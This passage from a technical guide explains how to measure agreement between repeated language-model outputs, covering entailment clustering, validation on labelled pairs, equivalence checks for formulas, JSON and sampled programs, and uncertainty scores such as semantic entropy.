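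Two pictures of "three red cups on a table" may differ in many ways and both be right. A tester can compare their embeddings from a model such as CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space. CLIP similarity mostly reflects the subject and may not reveal a fourth cup. The tester can instead have a vision model count the cups and name their colour in each image, then compare the replies. This is slower but checks the details given in the prompt. Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common score for image generators, compares two sets of images, so it can't show whether two particular images agree.

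### How well the measures match human ratings

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of these measures on repeated answers from language models in *Estimating LLM Consistency*. They took 50 questions about short stories from the CoQA dataset and 50 real chatbot users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. One of three open-weight models answered each prompt ten times, which gave 1,000 responses and 4,500 pairs of responses to the same prompt. Of these pairs, 2,938 were unique.

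The researchers had 2,976 people in the United States each rate five pairs for similarity of meaning on a six-point scale. Every unique pair got at least five ratings, and its human score was the average after the highest and lowest were dropped. The table gives Spearman correlations with these scores. A correlation of 1 means a measure ranked the pairs exactly as people did, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. USE is the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model from 2018.

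| Model | Prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Story questions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Real users | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Story questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Real users | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | Story questions | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | Real users | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
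| All | Both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Overall, the measures performed similarly, and counting words did about as well as comparing embeddings. The kind of prompt made more difference. Most correlations were above 0.8 on story questions, but none exceeded 0.70 on real users' prompts.

Repeated answers may explain part of this. Wu and colleagues say the correlations cover all 4,500 pairs, including pairs of identical texts, which any measure will score as perfect matches. Only about 52% of Gemma's pairs and 56% of Llama's were unique, compared with 89% of Mistral's, and Mistral had by far the lowest correlations on story questions. If identical pairs did raise the correlations for Gemma and Llama, the measures are worse at comparing texts that differ than the overall correlations suggest.

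The researchers also averaged each response's similarity to the other nine. USE was again the best of the existing measures, with a correlation of about 0.8. It beat semantic entropy, which is a score based on entailment groups. A weighted combination of 16 statistics from the model's own token probabilities did equally well without comparing any responses, but the researchers had to fit the weights to human ratings.

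The models in this study had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, small even for 2025, and their responses averaged only 53 tokens. The researchers removed coding questions, tested entailment only through semantic entropy and didn't test a judge model. The results are therefore weak evidence about how to compare long reports from current models. Similarity is also a looser standard than equivalence. A rater could reasonably call A and D quite similar because they differ in one word, but a visitor who needs the month can't treat them as the same.

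### Faults that distort the scores

A sound measure can still produce meaningless results because of how a program applies it. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) published a log of such faults in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, their study of when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. They treated two answers as equivalent if entailment scores exceeded 0.5 in both directions, and they never varied this threshold.

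Added detail caused one fault in the test. Several sampled answers to a question about the capital of Australia correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. A short answer doesn't entail those additions, so the test put nearly every sample in its own group. The disagreement score reached its maximum although the answers were almost unanimous. A very high disagreement score on an easy question is a sign of this fault, and reading the samples is enough to confirm it.

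Their remedy was to extract a short final answer, either a number or the last sentence, before comparing. Taking the last sentence suits a model that reasons first and concludes at the end, but if an answer opens with Canberra, this picks up the invented history instead. Extraction also leaves invented details out of the comparison, and these may matter more to the user than whether the answers agree.

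A second fault came from the template, which placed each short answer after the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" to give the entailment model some context. The model was trained on ordinary sentences, and the unfamiliar format lowered its entailment scores even for nearly identical answers. Like the first fault, this one makes the measured disagreement too high, but here the samples look alike and none adds detail. Comparing an answer with itself reveals the fault, since the score should be close to 1.

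Removing the labels fixed the problem, but "March" alone is not a claim, so Kuhn and colleagues also supplied the question. Rewriting the answer as a full sentence, such as "The east wing closed in March", avoids both problems.

Other faults have more specific signs:

- **Numbers.** Lamb and colleagues found that entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", which shows up as separate groups for the same quantity. They convert all numbers to digits first.
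- **Dates.** The same models tend to match dates that are close but different, such as 20 December and 19 December 1988. Here the error looks like agreement, so nobody is likely to notice it without checking. Lamb and colleagues convert dates to a standard year-month-day form and compare the parts. For the museum question, comparing the months directly is safer than trusting an entailment model with "March" and "May".
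- **Number format.** Pishehvar and colleagues loaded their entailment model in a 16-bit format to save memory, and the program crashed. They went back to 32-bit numbers for that model.
- **Truncated text.** Some outputs hit the length limit in the middle of a character, and the invalid text crashed the program as it saved its results at the end of a full run. Replacing invalid characters immediately after generation prevents this.

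The crashes cost time but can't mislead anyone. Faults that leave the program running are more dangerous because the scores still look plausible.

### Wrong merges and wrong splits

Treating equivalent answers as different lowers the measured consistency, and treating different answers as the same raises it. These errors can cancel out in an average, so a plausible overall agreement rate doesn't show that the individual comparisons are right.

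Chejarla audited a small entailment model's merges of answers to trivia questions. Of 200 random pairs from the 9,812 it had merged, 175 were acceptable, 9 were debatable and 16 (8%) were clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong ones paired short proper nouns, such as "bagpuss" with "casper", or "kiwano" with "kiwi". Given the sample size, the true rate of clear errors is between about 5% and 13%, and only one person labelled the pairs. Chejarla didn't audit the pairs that the model had kept apart, so the rate of wrong splits is unknown. Using this model instead of exact matching also made agreement slightly worse at detecting errors, by 1.1 to 2.6 points of AUROC depending on the scoring method.

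*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites a 94% accuracy figure, which it credits to Lamb and colleagues, as evidence for judge models. But Lamb and colleagues describe grouping answers with an entailment model, so the figure may be weak evidence of how well judge models group them. The main problem in the audits behind the figure was apparently that answers that belonged together were split into separate groups. The paper reports that most of the errors involved wordy refusals, not substantive answers. Its own judge prompt does address this by labelling all refusals "Unknown".

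Judges can be too literal as well. For *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people graded 60 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 52 and then settled the other eight. The judge had rejected 10 of the 26 answers they accepted, each time because of a paraphrase, an alternative name or a different unit. It had accepted none of the 34 they rejected. This suggests that false matches are rare, but with only 34 cases the true rate could still be as high as 8%. The judge was also comparing answers with a reference, and it might be more or less strict when comparing two samples.

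### Validating a measure on hand-labelled pairs

These audits used different questions and different definitions of an error, so none of them can replace a check on the outputs being tested. The following procedure takes a day or two for a modest project.

1. Write down what counts as equivalent, with examples of permitted and forbidden differences. For the museum this might be "same month and same cause; extra details allowed unless they contradict".
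2. Test a few pairs with known answers: a text and itself, a close paraphrase, a changed month, an added "not", two refusals and two unrelated sentences. This catches faults such as the template problem before anyone spends time on labelling.
3. Draw about 200 pairs from real outputs. Take only one or two pairs per prompt, because pairs that share an answer or a question aren't independent. If nearly all of them agree, draw extra pairs that the measure separates, and allow for this when estimating error rates.
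4. Have two people label the pairs without seeing the scores. Report how often they agree, then settle the differences. If they often disagree, the rule in step 1 needs rewriting, and no measure can be expected to match it yet.
5. Split the pairs in half, keeping all pairs from a prompt together. Choose the threshold on one half and report the error rates on the other.

Small samples are risky here. Pishehvar and colleagues tested a signal that looked mildly useful on 15 questions, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63, but fell to chance level on 100 questions.

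The choice of threshold depends on which error does more harm. Suppose that the half used for choosing it contains 200 pairs (from a larger sample of 400), of which people labelled 120 equivalent and 80 different, and that a program gives these invented results:

| Threshold | Wrong splits | Wrong merges | Total errors | Total if a wrong merge counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 56 |
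| 0.7 | 20 | 6 | 26 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 51 | 53 |

If wrong merges and wrong splits are equally harmful, a threshold of 0.5 is best. But if people will act on any answer that the samples agree on, a wrong merge may let a mistake through, while a wrong split only sends a good answer for review. Counting each wrong merge as three wrong splits makes 0.7 best. Gautam and colleagues instead tuned their embedding threshold so that the final score would detect wrong answers as well as possible. That is reasonable for an error detector, but the resulting groups may not match what a person would call the same answer.

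The error rates can also correct a measured agreement rate. Let s be the share of equivalent pairs that the program matches and f the share of different pairs that it wrongly matches. Then

true agreement rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

At a threshold of 0.7, s is 100/120 = 0.83 and f is 6/80 = 0.075. If the program matches 40% of the pairs in a new batch, the corrected rate is about 43%. The correction works only if the new batch resembles the labelled one. A change in the model, subject, typical answer length or judge requires new labels.

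## Comparing code, mathematics and structured data

A computer can compare some outputs without a similarity score because it can work out what they mean. Two formulas are equal if they have the same value for every x, and two programs are interchangeable if they always return the same results for the same inputs. These checks can still fail, but usually for reasons unrelated to wording.

### Mathematical answers

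Before comparing answers, a program has to put each one into a standard form. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) chooses the form based on the type of the reference answer. "John has 8 apples." becomes 8, and a yes-or-no answer counts only if the text contains an unambiguous yes or no. When there is no reference answer, the tester has to state the expected type. The tester also has to set rules for what counts as a match. For example, 1/2, 0.5 and 50% are the same number, but 0.33 matches 1/3 only if the question allows rounding.

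To check whether two formulas are equal, a computer algebra system subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. Expanding the terms is enough to compare any two polynomials, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. But Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can decide, for every formula built from ordinary functions such as sine, exponentials and absolute value, whether it always equals zero. Non-polynomial formulas may therefore be equal even if the system can't simplify their difference to zero.

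The usual fallback is to evaluate both formulas at random points. A gap larger than rounding error proves that they differ. Agreement doesn't prove that they are equal, but it can be strong evidence. Two different polynomials of degree 10 or less agree for at most ten values of x, so a single random whole number between 1 and a million has at least a 99.999% chance of exposing the difference. The points must be drawn from the full range of values that matter. √(x²) and x agree for every positive x but not for negative ones, so they are equivalent if x is a length but not if x is a temperature in Celsius.

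Comparing whole statements requires a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Suppose two samples translate "there is no largest prime" into Lean, one as "for every n there is a prime greater than n" and the other as "the set of primes is infinite". A tester can have an automated prover derive each from the other, which is the formal version of entailment in both directions.

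This test can treat statements with different meanings as equivalent. Any two provable statements imply each other, because the prover can ignore the statement it starts from and prove the other from scratch. By that standard, "there is no largest prime" is equivalent to Pythagoras's theorem. This will happen more often as AI systems get better at proving theorems. Restricting the prover to a few simple steps that use the given statement helps, but then a failure may only mean that the derivation was too long. Two translations can also match each other while both misstate the original sentence.

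*FOLBench* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary prose by turning answers into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if" and "for all". It combines an equivalence check with tree edit distance, which treats each formula as a branching diagram and counts the symbols a program must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (edit cost) / (number of symbols in the larger formula).

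Tree edit distance and the equivalence check can disagree. Let P be "it floods" and Q be "the wing closes". "P and Q" becomes "P or Q" with one replacement among three symbols, so the similarity is 0.67, although the meaning is different. "If P then Q" is logically equivalent to "not P, or Q", but changing one into the other takes a replacement and an insertion, and the larger formula has four symbols, so the similarity is 0.5. Tree edit distance is useful for finding where two formulas differ, but the equivalence check is the right test of whether they match.

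### Structured data

Software often asks a model for JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. The order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning, but *Structure-BiEval* (2026) notes that BLEU and ROUGE penalize reordered fields and are insensitive to numerical precision. A field's position in the hierarchy does matter. If a model moves an address out of a user's record to the top level, every value is still right but the data no longer records whose address it is.

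Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, designed Semantic Tree Edit Distance (STED) for such outputs. Take these two records, an example from Amazon Science's *STED and Consistency Scoring* code page:

`{"name": "John", "age": 30, "city": "New York"}`

`{"name": "John", "age": 30, "location": "NYC"}`

1. The program turns each record into a tree. Here each tree has a root with three branches, one per field.
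2. It calculates the cost of changing each field of one record into each field of the other. The cost combines the difference between the field names with the difference between the values. The program compares names and text by their embeddings, while numbers must match exactly.
3. It finds the pairing of fields with the lowest total cost, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm. Name goes with name, age with age, and city with location. The order of the fields has no effect.
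4. It converts the cost into a score:

STED = 1 − min(1, (d + 0.1 × Δ) / m),

where d is the total cost of the pairing, Δ is the difference in the number of fields and m is the number of fields in the larger record. If a field contains a record of its own, the program repeats the steps inside it.

The code page gives a score of 0.865 for this pair. By the formula, d is 3 × 0.135 = 0.405, all of it from city and location because the other fields are identical. The small weight on Δ is worth testing before anyone relies on the score. The published formulas don't specify how much a missing field adds to d. If it adds nothing, leaving out the city would give 1 − 0.1/3 ≈ 0.97, a better score than renaming the field.

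Wang and colleagues tested STED on 75 JSON records that they altered in known ways. Flattening turns a nested record such as `{"user": {"name": "John"}}` into `{"user_name": "John"}`, and nesting groups flat fields under a new heading. The last two rows are averages over versions with 10% to 100% of the content changed. DeepDiff is a rule-based comparison tool.

| Alteration | STED | Tree edit distance | BERTScore | DeepDiff |
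|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields renamed, same meaning | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Flattened | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Nested | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Values paraphrased | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.805 |
| Values changed in meaning | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.799 |

STED is clearly the best of the four at detecting changes in structure, but it is much weaker at detecting changes in meaning. Wang and colleagues say that a threshold could separate changes in meaning from paraphrases. However, the average scores for the two groups are only 0.027 apart, and the scores for changed values have a standard deviation of 0.039, so any threshold would misclassify many records.

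The high scores for renamed fields are also debatable. A program that looks up "city" will fail on a record that uses "location", just as it will fail on a flattened one. For data with a fixed format, it is usually better to check the field names and types first and then compare each field by its own rule, such as an exact match for dates and identifiers and entailment for comments. *Object Aligner* (2026) criticizes STED for having only a few overall weights and no settings for individual fields. Its own score needs no embeddings, so it gives the same result every time, and the method also lists the repairs that would raise the score most.

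### Running sampled programs

Two programs can do the same job with different loops, names and libraries, and a single character can change what a program does. Comparing text is therefore even less useful for code than for prose, but a computer can run both programs and compare the results.

The tester asks the model for a function with a fixed name and parameters, samples several versions, and runs them on the same test inputs. The tester then groups programs that return the same output for every test input, counting a crash or timeout as an output. Returning the same outputs is an equivalence relation, so the groups don't depend on the order in which the tester compares the programs. Generated code can delete files or loop forever, so it should run in an isolated environment with a time limit.

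The test inputs often come from fuzzing, which makes small random changes to a few starting examples. For instance, a fuzzer might add 1 to a number, swap two items in a list or delete a character from a string.

Suppose the museum lets children under 12 in free and charges everyone else 10 euros. Someone asks a model for a function that takes a visitor's age and returns the price. Some of the sampled programs check `age < 12`, which is right. Others check `age <= 12`, which wrongly lets 12-year-olds in free. Comparing the programs' outputs separates them into two groups only if 12 is among the test inputs.

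### Incoherence and the error rate

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to bound how often a model's programs are wrong. It defines incoherence, I, as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a randomly generated input. The error rate, E, is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output on such an input. Unlike the error rate, incoherence can be estimated from the programs alone, without knowing the right answers.

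If each input has exactly one correct output, two programs that return different outputs can't both be right. Whenever they differ, at least one is wrong, and so

I ≤ P(program 1 is wrong) + P(program 2 is wrong) = 2E.

The error rate E is therefore at least I/2. A slightly tighter bound is E ≥ 1 − √(1 − I), because two independent programs are both right, and so agree, with a probability of at least (1 − E)².

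In the ticket example, suppose 80% of the model's programs are right and 20% are wrong, and the test inputs are whole ages from 0 to 79, all equally likely. Two sampled programs come from different groups with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and programs from different groups differ only when the age is 12, so I = 0.32/80 = 0.004. By the bound, the error rate is at least 0.002, and the true rate is 0.2/80 = 0.0025.

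These figures are small because the fault affects only one age in 80. A program that mishandles 12-year-olds is still faulty, so counting whole programs may be more useful. If two programs count as different when they give different outputs for at least one input, the incoherence is 0.32. At least 16% of the programs must then be faulty, or 17.5% with the tighter bound, compared with a true share of 20%.

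If the proportions were reversed, so that 80% of the programs were wrong, the incoherence and the bounds would stay the same. When all the programs agree, the bound is zero, which is uninformative.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on short Python tasks, 426 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. For each task, they sampled ten programs at a temperature of 0.6 and generated 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs. Among the tasks on which a model made any error, the programs disagreed on an average of 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, errors were less common but still occurred. The average error rate on these tasks was 19% for MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 11%.

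Incoherence was more useful for comparing models. Ranking the 16 models by the number of tasks with any incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the number with any error, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

With GPT-4o, two programs per task were enough to detect errors on 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks, ten on 72% and fifty on 81%. Going from ten programs to fifty raised the cost from about $9 to $44. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost. Adding test inputs helped least, with an increase from 100 to 10,000 raising detection only from 68% to 74%.

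Detection rates differed widely between models. Detection was highest for Llama 3.1 8B, a small and error-prone model, at 94% on MBPP and 92% on HumanEval. For Claude 4 Sonnet, which varied less between samples, it was only 40% on MBPP and 28% on HumanEval. Stronger models made fewer mistakes overall, but they repeated more of them across samples. Newer models will probably be harder to check this way.

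### One consistent but wrong program

Several tools detect unclear instructions by checking whether sampled outputs disagree. They assume that if a request has two readings, some samples will follow one and some the other. Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) and found that models often settle on one reading and repeat it.

One MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types, such as whole numbers, decimals and text. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for it returns the largest number, whereas the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number. Both readings are reasonable, but the programs all used the same one, so comparing them did not reveal the mismatch with the tests.

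Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B on 378 MBPP tasks, 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They also used versions of the tasks that other researchers had deliberately made unclear. MBPP had three such versions, with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. For each task, they sampled ten programs at a temperature of 0.8 and grouped them by their outputs on the benchmark's test inputs. They call it semantic collapse when all ten programs for a task fall into one group, and call the collapse detrimental if those programs fail the original tests.

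Unclear descriptions increased disagreement by a factor of 2.8 on average, but 50% to 73% of the unclear MBPP tasks still produced only one behaviour. Detrimental collapse affected 23% to 55% of these tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. It also occurred with the original descriptions, in over 3% of tasks on HumanEval, 10% to 16% on MBPP and 18% to 32% on LiveCodeBench. Deliberately unclear wording made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench, where the descriptions include example inputs and outputs that partly make up for it.

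"Wrong" here means different from what the task's writer intended. A program that follows another sensible reading of an ambiguous description counts as a failure, so these rates don't measure how often the models write bad code. Either way, the user gets a program that doesn't do what they wanted.

The table gives the percentage of original tasks with detrimental collapse for GPT-4.1-mini. The first three rows use a temperature of 0.8, and the last two use ten samples.

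| Setting | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 samples | 19.6 | 6.7 | 52.2 |
| 10 samples | 11.1 | 3.0 | 32.4 |
| 25 samples | 8.5 | 3.0 | 26.4 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 15.1 | 6.1 | 38.5 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 30.1 |

More samples and higher temperatures help, but a task is no longer counted in these figures as soon as one program behaves differently, even if that program is also wrong. Sampling until other readings appear can be expensive. To be 95% sure that any alternative behaviour has a probability below 1%, a tester needs about 300 identical samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for the MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples.

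They also simulated a coding assistant that asks the user a question whenever its sampled programs disagree. A second model, which was told what the user wanted, answered the questions. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% on the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the assistant returned a wrong program without asking a question, because its programs all agreed. When it did ask, it asked about a difference between the sampled programs, which could be minor if they were all based on the same, more basic misunderstanding. Asking a model directly to list the possible readings of a request might find some of these cases with less computation, but the study didn't test that.

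### Untested inputs and multiple right answers

Programs that agree on every test input may differ on others. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, so testers have to rely on choosing good inputs. If they test the ticket programs with 20 random ages between 0 and 79, there is a 78% chance that they never try 12 and so miss the fault. Tests should always include the values at and next to each limit in the task description.

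A model that writes the tests can build its own misreading of the task into them. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmark's inputs with generated ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of detrimental collapse rose by a relative 3% to 14% on most of the unclear tasks. On LiveCodeBench the rate fell by about half, which they attribute to test inputs that matched the model's understanding of the task.

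Correct programs can also disagree. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter from a book on fault-tolerant software, gives the example of an equation with several roots, where different methods may return different correct roots. The same can happen with a function that returns any two numbers from a list that add up to ten. The bound on the error rate doesn't hold for such tasks, because a difference between outputs doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. If correct results can differ only in order, sorting them before comparing solves the problem. Otherwise a program has to check each output against the requirement, for instance by adding up the two numbers.

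### The consistent comparison problem

Rounding can also make correct programs disagree, even on a task that seems to have only one right answer. Researchers encountered this problem in N-version programming. In this method, as Knight and Leveson describe it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, developers prepare several versions of a program, a computer runs them in parallel, and a voter compares the outputs and selects the majority result. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and cost was a major obstacle, but people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

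Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that voting can fail even when every version is correct. Rounding depends on the order of the calculations, as it does when a language model scores its tokens. Suppose that two versions of a program should raise an alarm if a total exceeds 0.3. In Python, a version that computes 0.1 + 0.2 gets 0.30000000000000004 and raises the alarm, while one that computes (1 + 2)/10 gets 0.3 and doesn't.

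The outputs can be completely different, so allowing a small tolerance when comparing them doesn't help. With more than one threshold, there may not even be a majority. In an example that the book chapter takes from Brilliant and colleagues, three versions calculate a value close to a threshold. Two get a result just below it and one just above, so that one takes a different path. The other two then compare another value with a second threshold, and rounding puts them on opposite sides of it, so no two outputs agree even though all three may be acceptable.

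Adding a tolerance to the comparison only moves the threshold. If the program treats anything up to 0.001 above the limit as equal to it, two versions can still produce values on either side of 0.301. Rounding the values first fails for a similar reason. Brilliant and colleagues proved that any rule that maps every pair of nearby whole numbers to the same value must map all whole numbers to one value. If 1 and 2 must share a value, and so must 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 share it too, and so on. Closeness is not transitive, which also caused the problem with grouping the museum's closure dates.

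Brilliant and colleagues proposed that each version signal when one of its comparisons is too close to trust, so that the voter can ignore that version's output. The disagreement between versions often passes once the input changes, but it can last if a version stores its decision, for example by marking a sensor as broken and never using it again.

Someone testing sampled programs has an easier remedy because they don't need an answer in real time. If two programs disagree near a threshold, the tester can rerun both with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. Rounding caused the disagreement if it disappears, but if it remains, like the one over 12-year-olds, the programs really do differ. Changing the input slightly is not a safe substitute, because the ticket programs agree at 11 and 13, so their real disagreement at 12 could be mistaken for a rounding error.

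## Turning many comparisons into one consistency score

Comparing every pair among five answers gives ten comparisons, which a tester must reduce to a single number to rank questions or flag doubtful ones. Many formulas do this, but the choice of formula usually matters less than the rule for deciding which answers match.

### Averages and clusters

The simplest summary is the mean pairwise similarity, which Raj and colleagues used for paraphrased prompts. For the museum answers, it is 0.1 under strict mutual entailment and 0.3 under a looser rule based only on the core answer (the month and the cause).

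Other summaries start from semantic clusters, groups of samples that give the same answer. The share of samples in the largest cluster is easy to explain but ignores how the other answers are spread. Five answers that split 3–2 and five that split 3–1–1 both score 0.6. The number of clusters ignores their sizes, so ten answers that split 9–1 and ten that split 5–5 both score 2.

Semantic entropy reflects both the number of clusters and their sizes:

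SE = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the probability of cluster k. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The score is 0 if all the answers fall into one cluster. With counts, it can't exceed ln n, which is 1.61 for five answers and 2.30 for ten.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. The steps below follow the revised version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024).

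1. Sample several answers to the same prompt and record the probability of every token. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Give each answer a weight, w_i = exp(average log-probability of its tokens).
3. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other in the context of the question, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches none, it starts a new one.
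4. Add up the weights in each cluster and divide by the total weight of all the answers. The results are the cluster probabilities p_k.
5. Calculate the entropy.

Discrete semantic entropy drops the weights and sets p_k to the share of samples in cluster k. It works with any model that returns text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the weighted version.

With counts, strict mutual entailment sorts the museum answers into {A, B}, {C}, {D} and {E}:

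SE = −0.4 ln 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2 = 1.33 nats.

Clustering on the core answer gives {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}:

SE = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.95 nats.

For the version with probabilities, suppose the weights of A to E are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. They add up to 1.8, so step 4 has to divide by the total. The entropy is 1.27 nats with strict entailment and 0.85 on the core answer. Both are lower than with counts, mainly because E, one of the dissenting answers, has a small weight.

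The answers are the same, so the gap between 1.33 and 0.95 comes entirely from the clustering rule. A system that flags scores above 1 nat would flag this question under only one of the two rules. Five samples can produce only seven scores (0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 and 1.61), so changing the rule moves the question two steps out of a possible six. A threshold from someone else's paper is unlikely to transfer, so anyone setting one should choose the clustering rule and the number of samples first, then fit the threshold to graded questions using that exact setup.

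Farquhar and colleagues give a real example of the problem. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Strict clustering separated the year from the full date, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

Even two scores called semantic entropy may come from different formulas. The 2023 version averaged −ln p_k over the clusters, giving each cluster equal weight regardless of size. With the core-answer shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, that gives 1.24 instead of the newer formula's 0.95. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the research group, OATML, reports that the newer formula works much better and that software bugs had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

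### How well semantic entropy detects errors

To evaluate a score, researchers have a model answer questions with known answers, grade the replies, and calculate the AUROC. For entropy, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have entropies of 0, 0.50 and 0.95, and two wrong ones have 0.67 and 1.33. The right answer has the lower entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a high value doesn't determine where to set a threshold.

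Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy with the old OPT models. With the largest one tested, its AUROC was 0.83 on about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and 0.77 on a similar number from CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage. Counting clusters instead gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed an average of 3.89 clusters when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

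The *Nature* study covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. It used 400 test questions from each. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it other samples | 0.698 |
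| Entropy without clustering | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy kept its advantage across model families and sizes, scoring between 0.78 and 0.81. However, asking the model about its own answer seemed to work better with larger models, so the gap may be smaller with current ones. The researchers also withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The method is designed to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, and not mistakes that the model repeats.

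### Scores that avoid hard clusters

Clustering forces a yes-or-no decision about answers that agree only in part, like A and C. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) instead treats the answers as points in a network. The link between answers i and j has weight w_ij, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions, and each answer has a link of weight 1 to itself. An answer's degree, d_i, is the sum of the weights of its links. The paper derives three kinds of score from this network, none of which needs the generating model's token probabilities.

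- Degree gives a confidence for each answer, d_i / n, and an uncertainty for the whole question, 1 − Σ d_i / n², which is the average distance between answers.
- The eigenvalue sum is Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k), where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). W is the table of link weights, D has the degrees on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. If the answers form clean clusters with all links either 0 or 1, the sum equals the number of clusters. Otherwise it gives a fractional count.
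- Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the answers and measures how far each one lies from the centre.

Unlike semantic entropy, degree and eccentricity can rate individual answers. Under the core-answer rule, A gets a degree confidence of 0.6 and D gets 0.2, although both belong to a question with an entropy of 0.95. This makes degree more useful than entropy for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

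On TriviaQA with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, keeping the half of the questions with the lowest degree uncertainty raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. Lin and colleagues also calculated the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more of the uncertain ones. Degree scored 85.3 and semantic entropy 79.2, compared with 61.2 for random rejection and 87.0 for perfect rejection. With Llama 2, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than degree, at 94.0 to 93.1. The three network scores performed similarly, and the choice of similarity measure made more difference.

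Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, extend semantic entropy itself to partial similarity. Let K be a matrix of similarities between answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1 and with no negative eigenvalues. If its eigenvalues are λ_i, then

KLE = −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i.

If the similarity is 1 within clusters and 0 between them, the nonzero eigenvalues are the cluster shares, so the score equals discrete semantic entropy. If C instead counts as half similar to A and B, the nonzero eigenvalues become 0.47, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.13, and the score is 1.26 nats, between the 0.95 and 1.33 that hard clustering gives.

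One way to build K is to compute the heat kernel, K = exp(−tL), where L = D − W, and then rescale the diagonal. The kernel gives two answers some similarity if they are linked through a third, and t controls how far this spreads. If t is too large, the entropy falls towards zero even for loosely connected answers.

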